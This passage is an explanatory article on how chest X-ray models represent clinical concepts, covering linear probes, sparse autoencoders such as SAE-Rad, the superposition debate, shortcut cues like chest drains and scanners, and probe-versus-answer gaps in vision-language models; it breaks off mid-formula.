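# Clinical Concepts as Internal Features of Medical Imaging Models

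## Chest X-ray models and what counts as an internal feature

A chest X-ray model is a neural network that takes a chest radiograph as input and returns labels, a diagnosis or a written report. In between, the network turns the image into lists of numbers. The list it computes for an input at a given layer is called an activation, and the activation that an image encoder outputs as its summary of the image is called an embedding. Training shapes these numbers to help with the task, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance.

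A concept is something a clinician would name in an image, such as a pacemaker or pleural effusion. Researchers who study the inside of medical imaging models ask whether such concepts have recognisable counterparts in the numbers a model computes from the image. The answer matters in practice because findings on hospital X-rays often occur together. For instance, many patients with air around a lung already have a drain in the chest, so a model that detects only the drain can appear to detect the disease.

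### Devices and diseases on the film

On a radiograph, air appears black, soft tissue and fluid grey to white, and metal bright white. Plastic tubes would otherwise be hard to see, so manufacturers build an opaque strip into many of them. *Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Gambato, Scotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the four devices in the table, and *Imaging in patients with acute dyspnea* (Milos, Bartha and colleagues, 2023) describes the signs of effusion and pneumothorax.

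| Concept | Appearance on a chest X-ray |
|---|---|
| Pacemaker and leads | A small metal box under the skin near the collarbone, with thin wires running through the veins into the heart |
| Central venous line | A thin opaque tube running from a large vein in the neck or behind the collarbone towards the heart |
| Endotracheal tube | A wide tube in the windpipe, visible by the strip in its wall |
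| Chest drain | A tube through the chest wall into the space around the lung, its opaque strip broken by a gap at a side hole |
| Pleural effusion | Fluid around the lung: a dense white area with a curved upper edge in the corner between ribs and diaphragm |
| Pneumothorax | Air around the lung: a thin white line at the lung's edge, with no vessel markings beyond it |
| Cardiomegaly | An enlarged heart: a heart shadow at least half as wide as the inside of the chest |
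| Atelectasis | Collapsed lung tissue: a white area that pulls neighbouring structures towards it |

Several of these signs depend on how the technician took the picture. Danzer proposed the half-width rule for the heart in 1919, according to *Systematic review and comparison of measurement methods for determining the cardiothoracic ratio* (2025), and it applies to films taken with the beam entering through the back. Most patients in intensive care cannot stand for such a film, so theirs are taken by a portable machine with the beam entering through the front. Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues (2009), in *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, explain that this view magnifies the heart. Many of the tubes in the data are in these same patients, so tubes and large heart shadows appear together partly because of how the films are taken.

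Lying down changes the other signs too. Fluid spreads out behind the lung and gives a faint veil over half the chest instead of a curved edge, and the white line of a pneumothorax may not show at all. Milos and colleagues report that atelectasis, which also whitens the lung, causes most of the false positives for effusion on bedside films. The direction of shift helps to tell the two apart, because a massive effusion pushes the heart away and collapsed tissue pulls the heart or diaphragm towards itself. *The effects of mechanical insufflation-exsufflation on lung function and complications* applies a European perioperative definition that includes this pull as a criterion. One clinical word can therefore cover several quite different appearances on the film, and a model could well represent them separately.

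### The presence of a line and the position of its tip

When a patient has a tube, clinicians order a chest X-ray to find out where its tip lies. They seldom need software to detect the tube itself, since a colleague placed it.

According to Gambato and colleagues, an endotracheal tube should end 5 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, give or take about 2 cm. A tube that goes too deep usually enters the right main bronchus, which cuts off air to the left lung and makes it collapse. Khan and colleagues put the share of misplaced endotracheal tubes at roughly 10%. They say the tip of a pacemaker lead should be at the apex of the heart, with no sharp bends in the wire. A chest drain should sit high and toward the front to remove air, or low and toward the back to remove fluid. Gambato and colleagues accept a central venous line with its tip in the right atrium, but Khan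 and colleagues count that position as a misplacement. A label such as "correctly placed" therefore depends on local convention as well as anatomy.

Some datasets record a device's presence separately from its placement. *CLiP, catheter and line position dataset* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2021) labels both the presence and the position of endotracheal tubes, feeding tubes and central lines. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) extracts each tube's type from the written report and records in a separate field whether the placement was correct. Where the radiologist gave no verdict, it infers this from the described tip location. *CARE-X* (2026) first detects the device and then classifies its placement.

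Most studies of internal representations report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the concept a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications in chest imaging* (2021) describes an algorithm by Kao and colleagues for detecting endotracheal tubes in newborns, tested on 528 images with a tube and 816 without. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 for the tube's presence, and its estimates of the tip's location were off by 1.89 mm on average. The tip error had to be measured separately because the AUROC for presence doesn't measure how accurately the algorithm locates the tip. According to the review, algorithms of that period were good at detecting the tube but worse at locating its tip exactly.

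### From pixels to an embedding

*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduces RAD-DINO, an image encoder that several studies of chest X-ray features use. RAD-DINO is a vision transformer with 87 million parameters. It divides a 518 × 518 pixel image into a 37 × 37 grid of 1,369 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token. The model also has a class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch and summarizes the whole image.

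Twelve layers then update these 1,370 vectors. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The vector at the class token's position after the last layer is the embedding of the image.

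The size of the grid's patches affects how small a detail the patch tokens can easily express. If the film covers 40 cm, each patch is about 1 cm wide, and an endotracheal tube that sits 2 cm too low is about two patches out of place. CheXzero, an older encoder that Pérez-García and colleagues used for comparison, divides a smaller image into 49 patches, each nearly 6 cm wide on the same film, so the same 2 cm error may fall within a single patch.

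RAD-DINO was trained on 838,000 images without any text. It learned to give matching outputs for small crops and large views of the same image, and to predict the representations of masked patches. MedCLIP, another encoder that recurs in this research, learned from images and report text together, matching them by the medical findings they share even when they came from different patients.

Four public collections supply most of the images:

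- MIMIC-CXR holds about 377,000 images with 227,000 written reports from a hospital in Boston.
- CheXpert, from Stanford, holds about 224,000 images with 14 labels that software extracted from the reports.
- NIH-CXR14 holds about 112,000 frontal images with 14 disease labels and none for devices.
- PadChest, from Alicante in Spain, holds about 160,000 images and a much finer vocabulary of 174 findings, with separate entries for individual devices.

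CheXpert has a single label, "support devices", for pacemakers, lines and tubes. Researchers who rely on it can draw conclusions about devices in general, but not about pacemakers specifically.

### From patches to a written report

A report-writing model uses a different part of the encoder's output. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024), trained on chest X-rays, keeps a retrained RAD-DINO frozen and discards the class token. A four-layer adapter network converts each of the 1,369 patch tokens into the kind of vector that the language model Vicuna 7B normally receives for a piece of a word. The language model, acting as decoder, then generates the report one piece at a time, based on the image tokens, the instruction and the text so far. MAIRA-2's predecessor, *MAIRA-1* (2023), also discarded the class token.

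Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues trained their dictionary, SAE-Rad, on RAD-DINO's class tokens, so its features describe a vector that MAIRA-2's decoder never receives. The patch tokens may well contain the same information, but that needs to be checked.

Besides the current frontal image, MAIRA-2 can also take a side view, the previous frontal image, the previous report and the reason for the examination. If the previous report mentions a pacemaker, the decoder can get the word "pacemaker" from either that report or the current image.

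### Three questions about a concept

The claim that a model represents pleural effusion could mean at least three things, and each requires its own experiment.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, used to test whether a concept can be read from a model's activations. The researcher freezes the model, collects its activations for labelled images, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. A good score on new patients shows that the activations carry information correlated with the label.

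When a concept is rare, a probe can look accurate even though most of its alarms are false. If 20 of 1,000 films show a chest drain, a probe that catches 18 of them and raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest produces 98 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six is right. The AUROC does not reflect this because it does not change with the share of positive images. Pérez-García and colleagues therefore preferred the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when false alarms far outnumber hits.

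A feature here means one entry in a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder has learned from a model's activations. Each entry has a direction in activation space and a strength for each input. Many papers use the word more loosely, for any property of an embedding. To find out whether a concept such as effusion has its own feature, the researcher looks for an entry that is active on images with effusion and inactive on the others. A feature that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

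A probe can succeed without such an entry. A linear probe on RAD-DINO's embedding has 768 weights and can add up many weak signals. For the label "support devices", it might sum one feature for leads, another for drains and a third for tubes, none of which represents devices in general. It might also use things that only correlate with the label, such as the magnified heart on a portable film.

Finding an entry that responds to a few well-chosen images is not enough either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compared features in two encoders for ordinary photographs. It found a feature for Brazil in CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. That feature responded to the flag, Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. The closest candidate in DINOv2, the image-only model from which RAD-DINO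 was developed, also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps.

To test whether a model's output depends on a feature, researchers have to intervene on the feature as well as observe it. Stevens and colleagues change the strength of one feature, rebuild the activation with everything else unchanged, and compare the output before and after. In their bird experiments, altering a feature for a marking changed the predicted species. They stress that a match between activations and a human concept does not by itself show that the concept drives a decision.

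Patient sex illustrates the difference between what a classifier can read from a model's features and what the model uses. Pérez-García and colleagues took about 60,000 MIMIC-CXR images whose reports noted no findings and trained linear classifiers on frozen encoders. The classifier using RAD-DINO's output identified the patient's sex correctly in 99.6% of cases, compared with 86.0% and 75.1% for two encoders trained with text. Radiology reports do not usually state the patient's sex, so a report-writing model built on RAD-DINO has almost perfect access to a fact it rarely needs to mention. The model could still use that fact indirectly, for example when judging heart size, but only an intervention would show whether it does.

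Even a feature that clearly represents one concept can have no effect on the output. The next component may discard the vector that contains it, as MAIRA-2 does with the class token, or another input, such as the previous report, may already determine the output. An output can also depend on a concept that has no single feature, because later layers can combine information spread across many directions.

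### Directions in activation space

The search for features rests on two hypotheses, which *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) gives as background to its method. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that an activation is a sum of such directions, each with its own strength. The superposition hypothesis is that a network whose activations have *n* numbers stores far more than *n* concepts. Their directions must overlap, because no more than *n* directions can all be at right angles to one another. The overlaps seldom cause problems if only a few concepts are active for any one input.

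RAD-DINO's embedding has 768 dimensions, so each of PadChest's 174 findings could have its own orthogonal direction. Superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions, is plausible for an X-ray encoder only if we also count everything else that varies between films, such as body size, age, the side of a finding, the angle of the beam and the make of the machine.

Evidence for superposition came from single neurons, the hidden units in a network's layers that each output one number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If neurons mix concepts like this, reading them one at a time doesn't separate the concepts, and a researcher needs another way to find the directions.

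The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries. For an activation *x*, the encoder computes a list of strengths *h*, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of *x*:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

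ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of *h* is that feature's strength for the input. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term is the sum of all strengths times a constant λ, and it penalises the network for using many features or large strengths. The loss uses no labels, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

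### A worked example with three concepts

Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, one for each of two neurons, and which represents three concepts as directions of length 1:

- pacemaker: (1, 0)
- effusion: (0.6, 0.8)
- cardiomegaly: (−0.6, 0.8)

If an image shows a pacemaker with strength 2 and an effusion with strength 1, its activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The first neuron's value of 2.6 mixes both concepts, with 2 coming from the pacemaker and 0.6 from the effusion. The second neuron's value is 0.8, but a heart enlarged to strength 1 would have produced the same value. A researcher therefore can't tell what is in the image from either neuron alone.

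The ideal sparse code is (2, 1, 0) for pacemaker, effusion and cardiomegaly, respectively. But because the three directions lie in a two-dimensional space, other codes also reconstruct the activation exactly.

| Pacemaker, effusion, cardiomegaly | Rebuilt activation | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (2.6, 0.8) | 3.0 |
| (2.6, 0.5, 0.5) | (2.6, 0.8) | 3.6 |
| (3.2, 0, 1) | (2.6, 0.8) | 4.2 |

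Reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish between these codes. Adding the penalty selects the top row because its strengths have the smallest sum, but that row may be wrong. If the patient really had a prominent pacemaker and a large heart with no effusion, the bottom row would be the true code, and the penalty would favour the wrong diagnosis.

The encoder also has to account for the overlap between directions. If it only measured how far the activation points along each direction, it would return (2.6, 2.2, 0), with the right two features on but both too strong. Training can correct for this. Encoder weights of (1, −0.75) for the pacemaker give exactly 2 on this image. But on an image with pacemaker 2 and cardiomegaly 1, the same weights give 0.8 instead of 2. The method works best when overlapping concepts rarely occur together, but a pacemaker and a large heart are not a rare combination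 in heart patients. The penalty also pulls all strengths somewhat below their true values, a bias that Abdulaal and colleagues discuss as shrinkage.

### The dispute over superposition

Whether real networks look like this example is now in dispute. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. The paper counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output as separate poles, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two clean poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

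The essay also gives a count for the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer once seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions cover coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, so one car neuron serves for many kinds of car. If the same held for radiographs, a small encoder would have a neuron for "some device" where a larger one would have separate neurons for leads and drains. But InceptionV1 is a convolutional network for photographs, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count for a chest X-ray encoder.

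Other work from 2026 partly supports the claim, but all of it is on language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what activates it. One of their neurons adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password-cracking program and the other about the author of a Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

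In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the selected parts of one model, and its prediction loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by applying the same loss limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A researcher tracing one prediction in a larger model would therefore have more neurons to read, even if each one is clean.

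For chest X-ray encoders, the dispute mainly affects which activations to study. Cammarata's counts are of hidden units inside a layer. Abdulaal and colleagues trained SAE-Rad on the class token, which belongs to the residual stream. Every layer adds vectors to that stream in arbitrary directions, and nothing in the architecture ties a concept to one of the token's 768 dimensions. Interpretable neurons inside the layers would not make those dimensions individually interpretable, so an SAE is still useful there. An SAE trained on the hidden units of RAD-DINO's MLPs would face a harder test, because it would have to be compared with the neurons themselves.

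## Probes trained on labels: what can be read from a frozen model

A linear probe turns the activation *x* that a frozen model computes for an image into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* to match the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible, usually with a small penalty on large weights.

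A probe on RAD-DINO's embedding has 768 weights and one offset, so it can perfectly fit even random labels on up to 769 images. Its score on the training images therefore means little, so researchers score it on new images, usually with the AUROC or AUPRC.

Both of those metrics measure only how well the probe ranks images. A probe that gives every film with an effusion 0.9 and every clear film 0.8 has a perfect AUROC, but its probabilities are badly off, since none of the films it gives 0.8 has an effusion. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the films it gives 0.8 have the finding. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across bins of predictions with similar probabilities.

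### From a probe to a concept activation vector

The weights of a probe define a direction in activation space. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues at Google used this to build concept activation vectors. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of images that show a concept from those of random images, and took the vector *v* perpendicular to the boundary. Then they measured whether a tiny step along *v* would raise the model's score for a class *k*:

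$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(x) \cdot v$$

The function *h*ₖ is the part of the network from the chosen layer to the class score. The method reports the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive and compares it with the share for vectors trained on random images. A plain probe only tests whether the concept can be read from the activations, while a concept activation vector also gives some evidence of whether the output is sensitive to the concept, though only for very small steps in the activations.

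Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a commercial model that drafts radiology reports, uses a simpler direction. It subtracts the mean activation of images without a finding from the mean activation of images with it, and scales the result to length 1. This difference-of-means direction needs no training, but it also includes whatever else differs between the two groups. Suppose activations are sums of concept directions, and half of the images with atelectasis also show an effusion, compared with a tenth of those without atelectasis. Subtracting the means then gives the atelectasis direction plus 0.4 times the effusion direction. A trained probe can learn to cancel the effusion part if its training set has enough images with one finding and not the other, but training does not favor this when the effusion helps predict the label.

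In Harrison.ai's model, the directions for atelectasis and consolidation have a cosine similarity of 0.77, and those for central venous catheters and endotracheal tubes have a similarity of 0.75, where 1 would mean the same direction. The company takes this as a sign that the model groups findings the way a radiologist would. But catheters and endotracheal tubes often occur in the same intensive-care patients, and that alone would make the two measured directions more similar, even if the model had a separate direction for each device.

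### Controls

A high probe score can come from what the model learned, from the network's architecture, or from a flaw in the data. Four controls help separate these causes.

One check on a probe is to shuffle the labels and train it again. It should score about 0.5 on new images, which is chance level, and a higher score means that information has leaked from the training set into the test set. The check is more sensitive if the researcher gives each patient one random label for all their films, because the probe can then beat chance only by recognising patients from the training set.

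Information about a patient can easily leak between the training and test sets when both contain that patient's films. NIH-CXR14 averages more than three images for each of its 30,805 patients. A patient with a pacemaker has it in every later film, so a probe that recognises the patient's ribs or body shape can predict the pacemaker label without representing the pacemaker. Putting all of a patient's films in the same split prevents this.

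Another useful baseline is the same probe trained on the activations of a network with the same architecture but random weights. Random filters preserve much of the image, so a bright metal box on a grey background may well remain detectable. Only the part of the score above this baseline is due to what the model learned. Researchers have made this comparison on CT and MRI, but rarely in the chest X-ray studies.

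Correlated findings are harder to control for. Ideally, the correlated finding is equally common among the positive and negative films in the test set, so that detecting it doesn't improve the probe's score. Few datasets are large enough to allow this for every pair of findings.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *CLEAR* and could partly see its cause. Their encoder, trained on 873,342 image–report pairs, scores each image against 368,294 short observations taken from radiology reports, so a linear probe on these scores shows which observations count most towards each label. For "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a widening of the heart and the structures around it, the top observations were all about atelectasis, according to the article's *Peer Review File* (2026). The two labels often occur together in the training data from Boston, and the probe had learned to predict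 enlarged cardiomediastinum from a finding that often accompanies it.

The team then refitted the probe on only the 49,167 observations about the mediastinum, without changing the encoder. The AUROC on test films from Stanford rose from 0.727 to 0.784. CheXzero, the older encoder, scored 0.896 on this finding when the researchers compared images with text phrases, but 0.728 when they trained a probe on the Boston labels. A low probe score may therefore reflect the labels as much as the model.

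One of the article's reviewers objected, rightly it seems, that an observation's score measures statistical similarity between image and text and doesn't confirm that the observation is in the image. The list of observations is good for spotting suspicious cues, as it was here, but it can't confirm that a cue is genuine.

### Which findings and devices probes can read

The supplement to *CLEAR* gives probe results for four encoders. The probes were trained on about 369,000 MIMIC-CXR X-rays and tested on 500 Stanford patients who were not in the training data. The table shows the AUROC for three of the encoders. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on general images and captions.

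| Label | CLEAR | CheXzero | OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.945 | 0.935 | 0.762 |
| Support devices | 0.928 | 0.852 | 0.753 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.894 | 0.679 | 0.487 |
| Atelectasis | 0.876 | 0.844 | 0.726 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.689 |
| Fracture | 0.720 | 0.673 | 0.289 |

The scores for effusion and devices hold up at a different hospital, which is good evidence that the encoders carry information about both. CLIP's 0.753 for devices is a useful baseline because it shows that a model without radiology training can pick up a fair amount from bright tubes and boxes. Most of the printed confidence intervals are less than 0.005 wide. With 500 patients, intervals that narrow can only reflect differences between training runs, not which patients were in the test set. CLIP's 0.289 for fractures is far worse than chance, which suggests that the scores for rarer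 labels depend on only a few films.

Han and colleagues tested these probes only at Stanford. For Vietnam, Spain and Indiana they report a zero-shot test, in which the model, without a probe, compares each image with a phrase such as "pleural effusion" and its negation. CLEAR's AUROC in the three places, in that order, was 0.904, 0.966 and 0.935 for effusion and 0.782, 0.825 and 0.840 for cardiomegaly. None of the three lists of findings tested includes a device.

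The clearest result for a single type of device comes from RAD-DINO. Pérez-García and colleagues trained linear probes on two external datasets, with five random seeds each. They used CANDID-PTX for chest drains, pneumothorax and fractures, and VinDr-CXR for effusion and cardiomegaly. Their AUPRC scores are given here as percentages. Random guessing would score the percentage of films that are positive, which is less than 2 for rib fractures. MRM is an encoder trained to fill in masked parts of images and reports.

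| Label | RAD-DINO | MRM | CheXzero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | 90.8 | 58.2 | 42.9 |
| Pneumothorax | 80.1 | 74.9 | 57.5 |
| Pleural effusion | 77.8 | 77.2 | 60.2 |
| Cardiomegaly | 69.9 | 79.7 | 74.4 |
| Rib fracture | 13.4 | 12.2 | 7.2 |

The gap for chest drains is by far the largest in the table. Part of it comes from image resolution, since a version of RAD-DINO that takes images 224 pixels wide does worse on this collection, though it still beats the encoders trained to match images with text. Pérez-García and colleagues also point to RAD-DINO's training on small crops and masked patches, which encourages attention to local texture. For cardiomegaly the gap is reversed, and they suggest that encoders trained with text do well because the heart is a large structure with clear borders that reports describe well.

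RAD-DINO's probe has a higher AUPRC for the drain than for the pneumothorax, although the two scores aren't strictly comparable because each depends on how common its label is. Any classifier built on this embedding can easily use information about the drain, whether or not it should.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* also separates devices by type, this time inside the language model that writes the answer. Its held-out AUROC was 0.965 for endotracheal tubes, 0.956 for pacemakers and 0.897 for central venous catheters. Scores for diseases were lower, at 0.832 for cardiomegaly, 0.797 for pneumothorax and 0.776 for effusion. These figures may be slightly too high, since the company appears to have picked the best layer for each concept on the same held-out films. Effusion ranks first in the CLEAR table and last here, so findings have no general ranking by readability. How readable a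 finding is depends on the model, the place in the model, and which films serve as negatives.

### Seventeen probes in MedCLIP

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) asked at what depth a shortcut appears in MedCLIP's image encoder. The encoder is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that processes the image in 16 successive blocks. The team froze it and attached a probe after each block, plus a seventeenth at the final pooling layer. Each probe averages its block's output over the image and applies one linear layer.

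They trained the whole set three times: for pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14, and for cardiomegaly and pneumothorax on PadChest. All splits kept patients apart. The final probe reached these scores:

| Task | All test films | By subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, NIH-CXR14 | 0.839 | with drain 0.840, without drain 0.812 |
| Cardiomegaly, PadChest | 0.905 | Imaging Dynamics scanner 0.917, Philips scanner 0.893 |
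| Pneumothorax, PadChest | 0.875 | Imaging Dynamics scanner 0.852, Philips scanner 0.801 |

All the probes in the study learned to detect diseases, not drains, so the evidence that MedCLIP represents drains is indirect. The researchers infer it from how the disease probes behave on films with and without a drain.

The gap of 0.028 between the drain groups is small and hard to interpret. The study's table of subgroup sizes suggests that each group has its own negatives. If so, every film in the drain group has a drain, and the drain can't help the probe tell positives from negatives. A probe that relied only on drains would score 0.5 in both groups. The scores show that the probe also responds to something else, but they don't measure how much it relies on the drain.

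A better sign of a shortcut is a pooled score higher than the score in any subgroup, because a probe can raise its pooled score by telling the subgroups apart. Pneumothorax on PadChest showed this pattern. The pooled AUROC was 0.875, higher than on either scanner alone, and 78 of the 82 positive test films came from the Philips machine. The other scanner had only four positives, so this is weak evidence that the probe partly learned which machine took the picture.

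To study the effect of depth, Pedersen and colleagues measured confidence, defined as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Boland and colleagues had earlier planted artificial cues in training images and found that noise spread over the whole image affected confidence in early layers, while a small coloured square affected it in late ones. A drain is also a local object, so it should affect confidence in late layers. On NIH-CXR14, the curves for all groups stayed low and flat over the first 13 blocks and separated at block 13. Films with pneumothorax ended at a confidence between 0.35 and 0.41, while films without it stayed below 0.25. Among the latter, those with a drain had higher confidence.

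The study interprets this pattern as a localised shortcut, but there are reasons to doubt that. The confidence measure does not show which answer the probe favoured, so a higher value for drained films without pneumothorax could mean that the probe was leaning towards a false alarm or that it was more firmly correct. The curves for cardiomegaly, which did not involve drains, also jumped at block 13. The jumps may instead follow the architecture. A ResNet-50 arranges its blocks in stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3, and the number of channels doubles at each new stage. If the paper counts blocks from zero, block 13 opens the last stage, and block 3, where the PadChest pneumothorax curves jumped, opens the second. Running the same 17 probes on an untrained ResNet-50 would settle whether the architecture explains the jumps, but the study does not include that comparison.

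All three final probes were poorly calibrated and overconfident. The worst was the probe for pneumothorax on PadChest, which had only 248 positive films among 69,122 for training. Probes on frozen encoders are not always poorly calibrated, since CLEAR's had an expected calibration error of 0.072 at Stanford. The shortage of positive films probably explains much of the difference, and Pedersen and colleagues say that it can strongly distort both kinds of curve.

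The drain labels are another problem. People marked drains on the films with pneumothorax, and a network trained on those marks labelled the rest. The network labelled 10,494 of the 22,931 test films without pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems a lot. It also missed drains. When the researchers inspected five images by eye, three labelled "no drain", all without pneumothorax, showed one. Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but any comparison between "drain" and "no drain" in this data mixes the two groups to an unknown extent. The researchers also found a greyed-out image in NIH-CXR14 and, in PadChest, a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

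### What a model answers and what a probe reads

A model that gives a wrong answer may still contain the information needed to answer correctly. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) tested this on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. The questions came from PathVQA, which covers pathology images, and from SLAKE and VQA-RAD, which cover radiology. All the questions had fixed answer options, mostly yes or no.

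For each question the team compared two answers from the same frozen model. One was the option the model chose when prompted. The other came from a probe on the activation at the last token of the input, where the model has taken in both image and question. They trained one probe per layer on up to 1,000 questions, chose the best layer on separate validation data, and scored it on 263 to 500 test questions. These are the accuracies for eight general-purpose models with 1 to 30 billion parameters:

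| Collection | Prompted answer | Probe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 55–63% | 82–87% | 19–31 |
| SLAKE | 62–81% | 80–87% | 6–18 |
| VQA-RAD | 52–78% | 72–81% | 3–20 |

In a layer-by-layer test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe's score rose from about 50%, which is chance, to 80.4% at layer 28. Medical training didn't reliably help. In six of 14 pairs of a general model and its medically trained version, the general model's probe did better.

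Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is often getting knowledge out of the model rather than a lack of knowledge. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe was trained on up to 1,000 labelled answers and the prompted model was given none. The team therefore also fine-tuned two models on each collection's full training set and compared again. The probe still scored higher on SLAKE (84.7% against 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% against 59.5%). On PathVQA, which had shown the biggest gap in the table, the prompted answers caught up after fine-tuning, so that gap probably had more to do with the style of the questions than with hidden knowledge of pathology.

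As a control, the researchers retrained the probes with every image replaced by a black one, and again with images paired with the wrong questions. On VQA-RAD, the probe on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision fell from 76.0% to 68.4% with black images, while the model itself got 68.1% when prompted with the real images. A probe without access to the images can therefore score as well as the prompted model on that collection, by learning which answers tend to go with which questions. The image matters more on SLAKE, where the probe dropped from 82.4% to 67.2% without it.

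So these activations contain visual information that the models fail to use in their answers, but less than the reported gaps suggest. MedProb also doesn't test individual concepts. Its probes predict which answer option is correct, whatever the question, so none of their directions represents effusion or a pacemaker.

### Readable information that a model may not use

Probes can also recover information that radiologists don't read from a film. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could predict patients' recorded race from chest X-rays, though nobody could identify which part of the image made this possible. Glocker and colleagues followed up in 2023 by freezing networks trained to detect disease and training a new output layer to predict race. They concluded that accurate predictions of race from this layer don't establish that the networks use the same information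 to predict disease. Patients' age and sex can also be predicted from RAD-DINO's embedding, though the model was trained without labels for either.

An encoder is trained before its later tasks are known and keeps a lot of information about each image, so a good probe score is weak evidence that the model uses the concept. Nourbakhsh and colleagues point out that a linear probe can also miss a concept the model does encode, because the concept may be spread over several layers or stored in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

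In Harrison.ai's model, a direction that identifies a concept accurately can fail to raise the score of the word for that concept. The company added each concept's direction to the model's activations on films without the finding and measured the change in the word's score. Adding the pacemaker direction raised the score by 5.86. Adding the central venous catheter direction lowered it by 2.13, although the probe for catheters had an AUROC of 0.897. For nine of the 17 chest concepts, adding the direction at double strength made the model less likely to produce the word, and so did subtracting it. The change to the activations was as large as a typical activation, and a change of that size may disturb the model whatever its direction. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* gives no results for random directions of the same length, a comparison that Kim and colleagues included in their method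 in 2018.

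## Features learned without labels in chest X-ray encoders

A probe can only find a concept that someone has labelled. CheXpert's 14 labels don't include piercings or films with black and white reversed, so nobody can use them to train a probe for either. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find concepts that no one thought to look for. Most doubts about the published dictionaries concern the next step, working out what each feature responds to.

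### SAE-Rad's dictionary

Abdulaal and colleagues released SAE-Rad in October 2024, apparently the first dictionary of this kind for a chest X-ray encoder. They trained it on RAD-DINO's class tokens for 239,931 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The dictionary has 49,152 entries, 64 times the number of dimensions in a class token.

To reduce shrinkage, the downward pull of the penalty on the strengths, SAE-Rad uses a gated encoder, which computes the strengths along two paths:

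$$h = \mathbf{1}\big[W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{mag}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{mag}}\big)$$

The left factor is the gate. It equals 1 for the features that are on and 0 for the rest. The right factor sets how strong each feature is, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Writing *g* for the gate's values before the on/off step, with negative ones set to zero, and *d*ᵢ for the decoder column of feature *i*, training minimises

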